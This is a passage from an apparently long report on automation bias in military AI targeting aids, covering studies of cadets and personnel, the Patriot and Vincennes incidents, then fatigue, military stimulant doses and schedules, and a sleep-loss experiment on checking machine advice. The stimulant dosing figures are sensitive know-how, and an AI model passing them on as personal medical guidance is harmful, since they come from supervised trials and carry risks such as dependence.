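The adviser's description also influenced cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are honest. In the experiment, however, advice from the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were responding to the description.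 A manufacturer's exaggerated claims might influence them in the same way.

The experiment grew out of a larger one by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 members of the public are a subset of them. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Cadets know more about AI than the public, so their lower error rate fits this pattern. But in the West Point comparison, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether knowledge of AI explains the cadets' lower error rate.

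The study has other limits. Cadets are not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets three years later. The cadets were mostly men and the public sample mostly women, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

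Participants in the West Point study decided before they saw the AI's recommendation, which probably made them look more careful than they would be at work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide first. The officer in the headquarters, however, sees the software's mark on the building before she has formed her own view.

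### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, and the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

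Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars who assume that operators will defer to machines. He warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

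The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to a recommendation simply because a computer made it. But it is a difference in approval rates, and rejecting a strike is an error only if the strike was lawful and well founded. When many civilians might die, extra reluctance to act on software could be good judgement. A preference for human sources also doesn't show that people examine either source well, since an officer might approve 70% of the software's targets and 80% of an analyst's without scrutinising any of them.

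The finding also seems to conflict with accounts of reviewers who "rubber-stamped" Lavender's names, but the two may describe different situations. Participants in an experiment consider a few strikes and know that researchers are watching, while reviewers in Gaza faced a long list in the first weeks of a war and followed a policy that commanders had already set. Reviewers could prefer human intelligence in principle and still approve the machine's list when the job required it.

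### Australian cadets with labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested actions rather than survey answers. In 2024 they showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy a series of roughly 20-second video clips. The trainees used a mouse to control a simulated remote gun and protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

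In half of the scenarios, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. Some clips had correct or wrong labels of the kind image-recognition software produces, and others had no labels. The cadets' decisions were not significantly better with correct labels or significantly worse with wrong ones. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the researchers had told them the labels could be inaccurate.

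Ignoring the labels kept the cadets from being misled by wrong ones, but they could have used the help of correct ones. If we treat the published estimates for the sharper footage as a standard logit model, they imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, so they often shot someone who posed no threat. This looks like a harmful case of algorithm aversion, although cadets may not have had time to read the labels while watching the person.

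With 81 participants, the study rules out a large effect of the labels on these clips, but they could still have shifted decisions by several percentage points in either direction. The task also favours human perception, since the cadets could see the person directly, while most of what makes a building a command post is invisible to the officer viewing it from above.

Civilian studies may help explain why the military studies find so little automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that resembled their work, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. People who know and care about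 a task seem harder to mislead, at least for the length of an experiment.

### What training and explanations can do

Manzey and colleagues offer the best evidence for training people by letting them see the machine fail. Students who had met one wrong diagnosis later checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept up the checking. An armed force could copy this cheaply by planting errors in training exercises, and perhaps occasionally in a live queue if it could reliably remove them before a strike.

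Warnings alone are less dependable because they do not show people which recommendations to doubt. The students in the first experiment knew the aid might be wrong, but 43% still accepted its first mistake. The Australian cadets received a similar warning and may have ignored the labels altogether.

The West Point results are often taken as support for military education. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says they suggest that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but notes that cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The headline goes further than the study, because Kahn and colleagues did not give some cadets a course and withhold it from others. The difference could come from how cadets are selected, their motivation or their skill at recognising aircraft.

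Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli study they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. These findings are consistent if explanations help mainly by making the AI's answer easier to check. An officer who is told only that "vehicle patterns and radio traffic match a command post" has a reason to agree with the software, but she could find out that it is wrong if it also linked to three dated photographs and the original intercept.

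This also affects how to judge the Israeli result, in which personnel given more detail approved the software's targets about as often as those proposed by humans. That is an improvement if they had been rejecting good recommendations, but it would lead to more mistaken strikes if the detail also made bad recommendations more persuasive. To find out, researchers would need to attach equally polished explanations to right and wrong targets and count how often people could tell them apart.

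### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Real incidents show both kinds of failure, with much worse consequences. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries twice misclassified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues (2024) trace the crews' trust to the US Army's choices. Its 2002 guidance set automatic engagement as the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. The system also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. This resembles the loop in the laboratory, except that the Army as a whole had learned to trust the system and passed that trust on to crews who may never have seen it work.

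The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the incidents in 2005, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. Automation bias was therefore one cause among several. A crew with a poor display and seconds to decide might have fired even if it had been sceptical of the system's advice.

The Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, is the standard counterexample. Kahn and colleagues (2026) write that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct output, but the 2024 paper says only that they did not seem to recognise it. If the 2024 paper is right, the crew were more like the students who opened the right reading but remembered the wrong value, and better calibrated trust would probably not have helped them.

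The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Distrust of equipment can make such a situation worse, because doubting the machine protects civilians only if the crew holds fire when unsure. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty, yet it tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it gives no correct response.

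We cannot calculate an error rate from either case. We remember these engagements because people died, and there is no matching count of the times a Patriot crew refused a bad track or an Aegis crew accepted a good one. The incidents therefore do not contradict the 8.3% from West Point, but they show that an armed force's doctrine and training can make crews prone to wrongly following or wrongly rejecting machine advice, which an experiment on individuals would miss.

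### What the experiments leave out

The West Point and Australian tests are too short to show how operators' checking changes over weeks of use. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each participant received only four or five AI recommendations. The Australian cadets watched 12 short clips. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* quotes one user who described spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. Kahn and colleagues (2026) doubt the early reports of such short reviews, but dozens a day is plausible for a busy cell, and an officer at that pace would see more recommendations early in a single shift than a West Point participant saw in the whole survey.

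The West Point advice was also wrong about half the time. A headquarters would soon stop using an aid that unreliable, and it cannot give users the long run of good advice that makes a rare error hard to catch. Researchers would need hundreds of trials per person to test a system that is right 99 times in 100. The expense probably explains why the military studies have not done this.

Command pressure is missing too. No cadet had a colonel pressing them to finish the list, and none faced blame for letting a real target escape. Kahn and colleagues (2026) point out that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even if the individual operator is unbiased. They suggest testing this with experiments on teams. Pressure could also encourage operators to reject the machine's advice, for example where a commander has made clear that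 civilian deaths will end careers.

In all three military studies, participants judged a ready-made case. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, is more worried about an earlier stage, where AI decides which options reach a commander. A commander could weigh three targets carefully and never learn that the software had discarded a fourth option that would have harmed nobody. An experiment on this would have to measure omission errors, which none of the three studies did.

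Fatigue may be the most important omission for the officer who has been awake for 20 hours. A laboratory experiment has examined sleep loss and decision aids, but none of the three military studies set out to compare tired operators with rested ones. It is hard to predict how tired operators would behave by studying rested ones. A tired officer might skip the old imagery and accept the recommendation, or open the imagery and fail to notice what it shows. She might also reject a correct warning because reconsidering her first impression takes effort.

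## What stimulants, sleep and scheduling do for tired operators

If the officer in the headquarters got up at 7 a.m. and has been awake for 20 hours, it is now 3 a.m. She took her stimulant at midnight. A Dutch air force trial tested 32 volunteers in almost exactly this position, so there is good evidence on how fast she would react to a signal on a screen, but much less on how well she would judge a building.

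### Why alertness falls

Sleep pressure, the drive to fall asleep, builds with time awake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* that the chemical adenosine accumulates in the brain during sleep loss, increasing sleep pressure and weakening attention. The body clock also lowers alertness at night, even in people who slept during the day. Caldwell (2003), in *An Overview of the Utility of Stimulants as a Fatigue Countermeasure*, puts the worst hours between 2 and 5 a.m. At 3 a.m., the officer has both high sleep pressure and a body clock near its lowest point.

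People who work through the night often feel better after sunrise, because their body clock is making them more alert again. Caldwell warns that, because they still haven't slept, they may be unprepared for a further drop in alertness later in the day. US Air Force pilots showed this pattern in a simulator, flying only slightly worse at 4 a.m. than at 11 p.m., but much worse at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m., when they had been awake for 26 to 31 hours.

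Very tired people also fall asleep briefly without meaning to. One of those pilots nodded off at the controls and lost 848 feet of altitude before he woke. An officer at a desk would have no loss of altitude to show her that she had slept, so she could lose ten of her 120 seconds without knowing it.

Estimates of the overall loss vary with the task. Caldwell cites an estimate that useful mental work falls by 25% for each 24 hours awake. The estimate closest to the officer's job comes from a 1985 study by Angus and Heslegrave, which simulated command-and-control work. Mental performance fell by about 30% after one night without sleep and 60% after two.

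### What fatigue models predict

Planners can turn a record of someone's sleep into a predicted performance score. The US Air Force's Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool does this from the amount of sleep a person has had and the phase of the body clock. A much simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the principle:

predicted effectiveness = 100 − hours awake + body-clock adjustment

Suppose the adjustment runs from +10 in the early evening to −10 at 3 a.m. The officer's score at 3 a.m. is then 100 − 20 − 10, or 70. A colleague who slept fully during the day and got up at 7 p.m. for the night shift scores 100 − 8 − 10, or 82.

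Sleep on earlier nights also affects the score. Suppose a person loses one point for each hour awake and regains two for each hour asleep, so that eight hours of sleep make up for 16 hours awake. Someone who sleeps six hours a night loses 18 points a day and regains 12, so after three such days she starts her shift at 82 instead of 100. Real models are less linear, but they also need several days of sleep records to be useful.

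Caldwell shows the Air Force tool's prediction for a real military exercise. After 18 to 22 hours awake, predicted effectiveness fell to about 67% of its best level, below the chart's danger threshold of 75%. With only two-hour naps on the second and third days, the score would have dropped below 50%. Caldwell compares the low point, at about 3 a.m. after nearly 24 hours awake, to a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 to 0.10%.

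A score of 67% predicts the officer's general efficiency, mostly as measured by tests of speed and attention. It doesn't mean that she will get a third of her targets wrong, and it can't predict whether she will notice a playground in last week's imagery. It is also an estimate for an average person. Naval Medical Research Unit Dayton notes that some people are much more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, but a model that uses only sleep times would give them all the same score if they slept at the same times.

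The body clock assumed by a fatigue model can be wrong by hours. F-117 pilots reached their worst point later in the day than Army helicopter pilots had in earlier studies, probably because they normally worked later shifts. A model is therefore more useful for comparing two rosters than for deciding whether a particular officer is fit to approve a strike.

### Sleep, naps and rosters

Sleep is the only countermeasure that removes the cause of fatigue. *Stimulant Use as a Fatigue Countermeasure in Aviation* (Ehlert and Wilson, 2021) advises sleeping well before a flight and taking planned naps before relying on stimulants. The same order makes sense in a headquarters. A nap reduces sleep pressure, but its main side effect is grogginess on waking, so an officer should not approve a strike in her first few minutes back at the desk. A long nap late in the day can also delay the next full sleep.

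Naps can be difficult to arrange. Caldwell points out that a nap has to be long enough, timed to suit both the body clock and how long the person has been awake, and taken somewhere quiet. In a survey of US Army pilots, 26% complained of poor sleep in the field or while travelling, compared with 5% at their home post. For this reason, the Dutch air force lets its pilots take certain sleeping drugs before flights.

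Scheduling can prevent much of the fatigue, but the body clock takes several days to adjust to a new shift, and many people never fully adjust to nights. Rotating staff every few days may therefore leave everyone's body clock slightly out of step with their shift. Running three well-rested eight-hour shifts would solve most of the problem, but Caldwell calls this a daunting task for a force that had shrunk by more than a third since 1990.

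That argument is weaker for a headquarters than for an aircraft, because another officer can usually relieve someone at a desk, while nobody can replace a bomber pilot 15 hours into a flight. A targeting cell's need for stimulants therefore depends partly on how many people the commander has assigned to it.

Several popular remedies do very little. Brief exercise helps for a short time and may leave people sleepier afterwards. In studies of tired drivers, cold air and noise were almost useless. Physical fitness helps soldiers keep marching but has little effect on how well they think when sleepy.

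### How the three main drugs compare

Caffeine, dextroamphetamine and modafinil are the stimulants that military aviators most often use. None of them replaces sleep.

| Drug | Main action | Usual military dose | Timing | Main side effects | Later sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | Blocks the receptors that adenosine acts on | 200–300 mg | Peaks in the blood after 30–120 minutes; half remains after 4–6 hours | Jitteriness, anxiety, nausea; regular users respond less | Can disrupt it, especially in people who rarely use caffeine |
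| Dextroamphetamine | Releases dopamine and slows its removal | 5–10 mg, repeated about every 4 hours in trials | A single 20 mg dose worked for 7–12 hours in people awake for 48 hours | Higher heart rate and blood pressure; risk of dependence | Can delay it |
| Modafinil | Slows the removal of dopamine; the full mechanism is unclear | 100–200 mg, sometimes repeated | Peaks after 2–4 hours; half remains after 12–15 hours | Headache; nausea and dizziness at higher doses | Pilots reported no harm |

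Caffeine hides sleep pressure without reducing it. Adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours and promotes sleep, is still there when the drug wears off, so an officer who drinks coffee at midnight may be sleepier at 6 a.m. than she expects. Dextroamphetamine and modafinil act mainly through dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in wakefulness and motivation, which may be why they can make people work harder as well as keep them awake.

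### Caffeine

Wang and colleagues combined seven placebo-controlled trials of caffeine in military personnel who had lost sleep. Caffeine improved vigilance and reaction speed by 0.73 standard deviations, complex thinking by 0.54, and performance on military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses by 0.45. An effect of 0.73 means the average person on caffeine did better than about 77% of those on placebo.

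Wang and colleagues' figures don't establish that caffeine does less for thinking than for vigilance, although they draw that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.93 for complex thinking and from 0.50 to 0.96 for vigilance, so the true effects could easily be equal. A difference is still plausible, and they suggest it arises because sleep loss damages working memory and reasoning in ways that alertness alone cannot repair.

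The "complex thinking" measures are a bigger concern because they include how quickly people answered logic questions correctly and how long they took to learn a sequence. A tired officer who reached the same conclusion sooner would score better on such tests, even if she had considered no more evidence. Similarly, caffeine restored the speed at which Canadian riflemen engaged targets but not their precision.

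The seven trials also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because two of them may report the same experiment. Each lists 20 special forces soldiers with the same average age, who took the same doses at the same times. Nearly all the participants across the trials were men, and many were elite troops, who may cope with sleep loss unusually well.

Trials with pilots are less consistent. In a simulated night mission in the U-2 spy plane, pilots who ate caffeinated food maintained their performance on mental tests, while the performance of those on placebo declined. A Finnish trial with 13 military pilots found no difference in flying performance, but its groups of six and seven were too small to rule out a useful effect. The caffeine group thought it was doing better, so those pilots may have been overconfident.

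### Dextroamphetamine

The best evidence comes from four US Army helicopter studies, which Ehlert and Wilson review. Pilots stayed awake for 37 hours, or 64 in one study, and took 10 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m. Each pilot completed both conditions in random order. Computers recorded how closely they held their heading, height and speed. In every study the drug improved performance on at least four of the six standard manoeuvres, with the clearest benefits often at 5 and 9 a.m.

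Three of the studies used a simulator and one used real helicopters. Caldwell and Roberts later compared two matched studies and found that the drug had a larger effect in the simulator than in real flight on five of the six manoeuvres. They concluded that its benefit in real flight was modest at best. Turbulence, noise and danger may help keep a tired pilot awake, which would reduce the drug's added benefit.

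Evidence from combat is mostly about what pilots chose and how they felt. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (Kenagy et al., 2004) analysed 94 bomber sorties by 75 pilots during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

| | Flights of 16.9 hours | Flights of 35.3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties on which pilots took dextroamphetamine | 97% | 58% |
| Sorties on which pilots napped | 13% | 94% |

Drug use was lower on the longer flights. Pilots on those flights had more chance to sleep, and they seem to have slept instead of taking the drug. This suggests that much stimulant use happens because pilots have too little chance to nap, although the two groups also flew different missions.

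Of the pilots who took dextroamphetamine, 97% said that it helped. These are self-reports with no placebo group, from pilots who had chosen to take the drug and had completed a dangerous mission. They are good evidence that pilots found the drug acceptable but weak evidence that it improved their flying. The drug remains controversial, partly because it was alleged to have played a role in the Tarnak Farms friendly-fire incident, although a later investigation discounted that claim.

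### Modafinil

Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues (2004), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil for Sustaining Alertness and Simulator Flight Performance*, tested ten F-117 pilots in a simulator while they stayed awake for 37 hours. The pilots took 100 mg of modafinil at midnight, 5 a.m. and 10 a.m. Their accuracy fell from its 11 p.m. level by an average of 27% with modafinil and 82% without it. The drug helped on six of eight manoeuvres, though one of those six results was borderline.

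These percentages are relative changes in a score that combines several flying errors, not shares of a pilot's ability, which is why accuracy on one turn could fall by 104% without the drug. The pilots were also not fully rested at the 11 p.m. baseline, having already been awake for about 16 hours. Modafinil therefore kept them much closer to their late-evening level but did not fully restore them to it.

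The design also had weaknesses. For five of the pilots, the results without the drug came from an earlier fatigue study in which they took no tablet. The other five took modafinil in their first session and a placebo in their second. Expectation could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because nine of the ten pilots could not say with any confidence when they had taken the drug.

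Modafinil improved the pilots' ratings of their alertness, energy and confidence, but did not clearly improve their ratings of fatigue or sleepiness. Caldwell and colleagues worry that people who cannot feel the drug working might take more than they should. In an earlier helicopter study, doses twice as large (200 mg) produced nausea, vertigo and dizziness.

A trial closer to real operations had a less encouraging result. Estrada and colleagues tested 18 helicopter pilots over two 40-hour periods without sleep, as summarised by Ehlert and Wilson. Each pilot received two of three treatments: three 100 mg doses of modafinil, three 5 mg doses of dextroamphetamine, or placebo. The pilots made 15 flights in each period, 12 of them in a real aircraft. Neither drug had a significant effect on flying, although pilots felt less sleepy on modafinil than on placebo.

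This doesn't prove that the drugs failed, because only 12 pilots received each treatment and the dextroamphetamine doses were half those in the successful studies. But it is consistent with the comparison between simulated and real flight, and it is a reason not to apply the F-117 figures directly to a combat mission.

### The Dutch trials

Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested the drugs over single nights instead of several days. Their 32 volunteers, 21 of them pilots, took a capsule at midnight, after a median of 17 hours awake, and then did tests until 8 a.m. Each volunteer took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine and a placebo on separate nights, in random order.

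Both drugs reduced the effects of fatigue on the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, the reaction-time test, within two hours. On a harder test, in which people steered a dot while watching for a rare shape, reaction times improved only after four hours, and steering accuracy did not improve significantly. So at 3 a.m., three hours after taking her tablet, the officer would probably respond to a simple signal faster than she would have without it. If she were doing two things at once, she might have to wait another hour for the same benefit.

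Caffeine and modafinil worked about equally well for most of the night, but modafinil worked better after eight hours because less of it had left the blood. In blood tests, the typical caffeine level fell by about a third between 3 and 8 a.m., while the modafinil level was the same at both times. Caffeine would therefore suit an officer who goes off duty at dawn, and modafinil would be better for one who must work until noon, although a good deal of it will still be in her blood when she goes to bed.

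Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues' volunteers correctly guessed which capsule they had taken 57% of the time, when chance would give about 33%, although the researchers say the volunteers did not work it out. Some may have recognised the effects, which could have influenced their sleepiness ratings but is less likely to explain their faster reactions.

The Dutch air force has also used modafinil on operations. *Subjective Effects of Modafinil in Military Fighter Pilots During Deployment* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2022) reports that 75 fighter pilots first tried it on the ground, and only one had side effects that mattered for duty. Pilots then took it on 192 flights in the Middle East, mostly at night. They reported a benefit on 182 flights (95%), strongest after two to three hours, and no harm to their later sleep.

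These effects are subjective. The study had no placebo, and on two-thirds of the flights pilots took the drug as a precaution, before they felt tired. A pilot who takes a tablet while alert and stays alert may credit the tablet. The study is more useful as evidence about safety, since serious side effects would probably have become apparent over 192 flights.

People also differ in how much modafinil helps them. Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, gave 11 Belgian student pilots two 200 mg doses during a night awake. On average, the drug improved their vigilance at 2 and 4 a.m. Differences in benefit between pilots were very stable, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Armed forces could therefore use a trial on the ground to learn who benefits, as well as who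 feels ill. With 11 participants, the 0.90 score is only a rough guide.

### Whether the drugs improve rested people

All of these trials tested restoration in tired people. The evidence for enhancement in rested people is much weaker.

In *Enhancing Operational Performance In Healthy Rested Soldiers with Pharmacological Stimulants*, Kelley, Goldie and colleagues (2021) analysed results from 25 US soldiers. On different days, each soldier took 200 mg of modafinil, 10 mg of mixed amphetamine salts (a relative of dextroamphetamine) or a placebo. Two hours later they began a series of mental tests, a simulated patrol and a shooting test.

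Amphetamine raised the soldiers' shooting rate from 0.95 to 0.98 accurate shots a second, or about 3%. It also made them about 3% faster on a test of switching attention. Modafinil slightly sped up reactions on one test of sustained attention, though most of that gain came from the soldier with the lowest reasoning score. It helped with nothing else. Neither drug improved memory for digits or reactions on patrol.

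Kelley and colleagues also say that amphetamine increased thrill-seeking, and that this effect alone might outweigh the benefit. Their data are less clear, because danger-seeking scores averaged 49.3 with amphetamine, 47.2 with placebo and 45.6 with modafinil, and only the difference between the two drugs was significant.

The result was more worrying for harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses from items that each have a weight and a value, trying to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

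Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $66, while B and C weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $50 each. A is the obvious first choice because it has the most value per kilogram, but then nothing else fits and the total is $66. The best answer is B and C, worth $100. A person has to give up A to find it, and in this respect the problem is closer to the officer's job than a reaction-time test is.

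The real knapsack problems had 10 or 12 items and a four-minute limit. Before each of four sessions, participants took 200 mg of modafinil, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 30 mg of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) or a placebo, and waited 90 minutes. Bowman and colleagues recorded every item that participants moved into or out of the knapsack.

Participants spent about 19 seconds longer on each problem with dextroamphetamine and about 29 seconds longer with methylphenidate, and made six or seven more moves. Modafinil produced smaller increases that were not significant. But with all three drugs, each move added less value on average, and the first full knapsack was further from the best one. Participants were trying harder but searching less systematically. Participants who gained the most value per move on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to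 improve.

The trial did not establish that people on the drugs found the best combination less often, because the difference was not statistically significant. Bowman makes that claim in an article for a general audience, *‘Smart drugs’ make you worse at solving complex problems, new study finds*. Overall, participants found the best combination about half the time. The total value they achieved on the drugs fell by a statistically significant amount, but apparently by only about 0.3% of the maximum. The loss of efficiency is much better supported than any large loss in the final result.

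An experiment with chess players gave partly different results. Kelley and colleagues describe the study, in which Franke and colleagues gave 39 rested players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three drugs made players think longer about their moves, so they lost more games on time. When the researchers excluded those games, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on caffeine or placebo. Thinking longer may therefore help when there is time, but the officer has only two minutes.

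Bowman and colleagues tested people in the morning and do not describe measuring their sleep. A stimulant might make a rested person's search less orderly and still help someone who can barely stay awake. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to people who had been awake for 20 hours.

### What the trials leave untested

Stimulants reliably restore part of a tired person's vigilance and reaction speed for several hours. They also help tired pilots fly accurately in a simulator, though the benefit in real flight is smaller and less certain. The officer needs these abilities because she cannot judge a target if she is asleep or has missed the alert.

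Her decision depends more on weighing conflicting evidence and changing her mind, which the trials barely examined. Some existing tests come closer, such as the card-sorting task that Naval Medical Research Unit Dayton included in its study of modafinil and sleep loss. In this task, a person works out a hidden rule and must abandon it when it stops working. Franke and colleagues found that stimulants made no difference to rested chess players' performance on it. The task is still simpler than deciding whether an old photograph outweighs a fresh radio intercept, because the person learns immediately whether each card was sorted correctly, while she may never learn whether she was right about the intercept.

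Most of the trials also studied pilots. The 12 studies that Ehlert and Wilson reviewed involved 164 pilots, usually on flights of an hour or less. A pilot who drifts off course can see the error on the instruments and correct it, but a staff officer may read summaries for 12 hours with no sign that her attention has slipped. If a drug helps less in real flight than in a simulator because flying is stimulating, a quiet headquarters at 3 a.m. may be more like the simulator, and the drug might do more to keep her awake there than it does for a pilot in the air.

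## How sleep loss changes the checking of machine advice

A stimulant may keep the officer awake at 3 a.m., but she still has to decide how closely to examine the building on her screen. Researchers have made opposite predictions about what tired people do.

If sleep loss makes operators save effort, they should rely more on the machine's advice. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while checking it against last week's imagery takes time and concentration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls people's preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias, and sleepiness probably makes shortcuts more attractive. According to NASA, some pilots use the autopilot as a backup when they feel sleepy in flight.

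One prediction is that tired people will check machine advice more because they know they are impaired. An officer who has just misread a grid reference, for example, might check the next one twice.

### Hockey's compensatory control model

Both predictions draw on a model that the psychologist G. R. J. Hockey published in 1997. Hockey wrote mainly about stress and heavy workload, but *Hybrid framework of fatigue* notes that he later accepted that the model also explains fatigue.

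In the model, familiar work runs almost automatically and takes little effort. According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, an "effort monitor" detects when a task demands more than this automatic system can supply, and a higher level of control takes over. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes the choice the person then has. She can put in extra effort, which protects the task but feels unpleasant, or she can lower her goal or drop it. She is more likely to put in the effort when the goal matters to her. Extra effort is limited, so losses tend to appear first outside the main task, for example in neglected side jobs, cruder strategies, bad moods or poor teamwork.

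How carefully the officer checks the machine's advice therefore depends a lot on what she regards as her main task. If it is to avoid striking the wrong building, she will keep checking carefully and neglect her log instead. She may check less carefully if she thinks her main task is to clear the list before the colonel's briefing.

Hockey's model is not an equation, but a simple rule shows how it can lead to either prediction. Suppose the officer checks a recommendation when:

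p × d × H > c

In this model, an operator checks the software's advice when p × d × H > c, where p is how likely she thinks it is that the software is wrong, d is the chance that her check would reveal the mistake, H is how bad a mistaken strike would be, and c is the effort of checking. With invented values of 1%, 90%, 1,000 and 5, the left side is 9 and she checks. Tiredness might raise the effort to 8 and lower her chance of spotting a mistake to 70%. The left side is then 7, and she skips the check. But if tiredness also makes her warier, so that she puts the chance of an error at 2%, the left side is 14 and she checks.

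A model that fits both results does little to help choose between them. Hockey's early test gave some support to effort-saving. Sixteen people ran a simulated process after a normal night and after a night without sleep. They did the main task equally well both times, but after the sleepless night they changed their strategies and did worse on side tasks with one of the two interfaces. The test did not include a decision aid that could give wrong advice.

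### The Berlin experiment

In 2011, the Berlin team of Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published a sleep-loss version of their earlier work, in which students looked after a space capsule's life-support system. They thought tired students might check the machine's advice less.

The researchers trained 32 engineering students for four hours, and all of them passed a test the next day. Each student then did two four-hour sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. The students had to get up at 8 a.m. on both days, and the team used activity monitors to make sure they did.

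The task was much the same as in the team's 2012 experiments, with an alarm to announce each fault. The aid only named the fault for half of the students, while for the rest it also carried out the repair steps once the student agreed. Students worked without the aid for the first and last 40 minutes of each session and with it for the two hours between. Each reading they opened to confirm a diagnosis stayed visible for only ten seconds. As side tasks, they recorded carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicked an icon whenever it appeared.

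The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in the first session and another 18 in the second, then got the next one wrong. Sixteen students encountered this mistake during the day and the other 16 at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (nearly asleep) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time on the vigilance test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
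| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

These results favour the caution prediction. The extra three seconds are weak evidence by themselves, because sleepy people do most things more slowly. But slowness doesn't explain why they opened more of the readings.

Five percentage points seems too small a difference to explain a fall from seven commission errors to one. The average hides what happened to a few people, though. The seven students whom the aid misled by day had become less thorough as the session went on, and at the critical fault they opened only 61.5% of the necessary readings on average. The nine who caught the mistake opened all of them. At night, nobody drifted in this way. (In the 2012 experiments, by contrast, many of the misled students had opened every necessary reading.)

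The numbers are small. By Fisher's exact test, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04 if time of day made no difference. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, it would have been about 0.11, which few researchers would call significant. Different students also met the mistake at night and by day, and the groups did their two sessions in opposite orders.

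The extra care had drawbacks. Students rated their effort higher at night, and their responses to the icon slowed as the session went on, even while they had the aid. Hockey's model predicts both effects in people who are protecting their main task.

The more automated aid had another drawback. Tired students who had it found faults as fast as they did by day, which students with the simpler aid could not do at first. But when the team removed the more automated aid for the last 40 minutes, the students who had used it had much more trouble at night than by day. The students who had been planning their own repairs did not have this extra trouble at night. A tired targeting cell could face the same problem if jamming or a network fault cut off its software at 6 a.m.

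### How far the result transfers

The officer has been awake for about as long as these students had been, and she is also working near the low point of her body clock. Her work differs from theirs, and most of the differences suggest that the Berlin result is optimistic for her.

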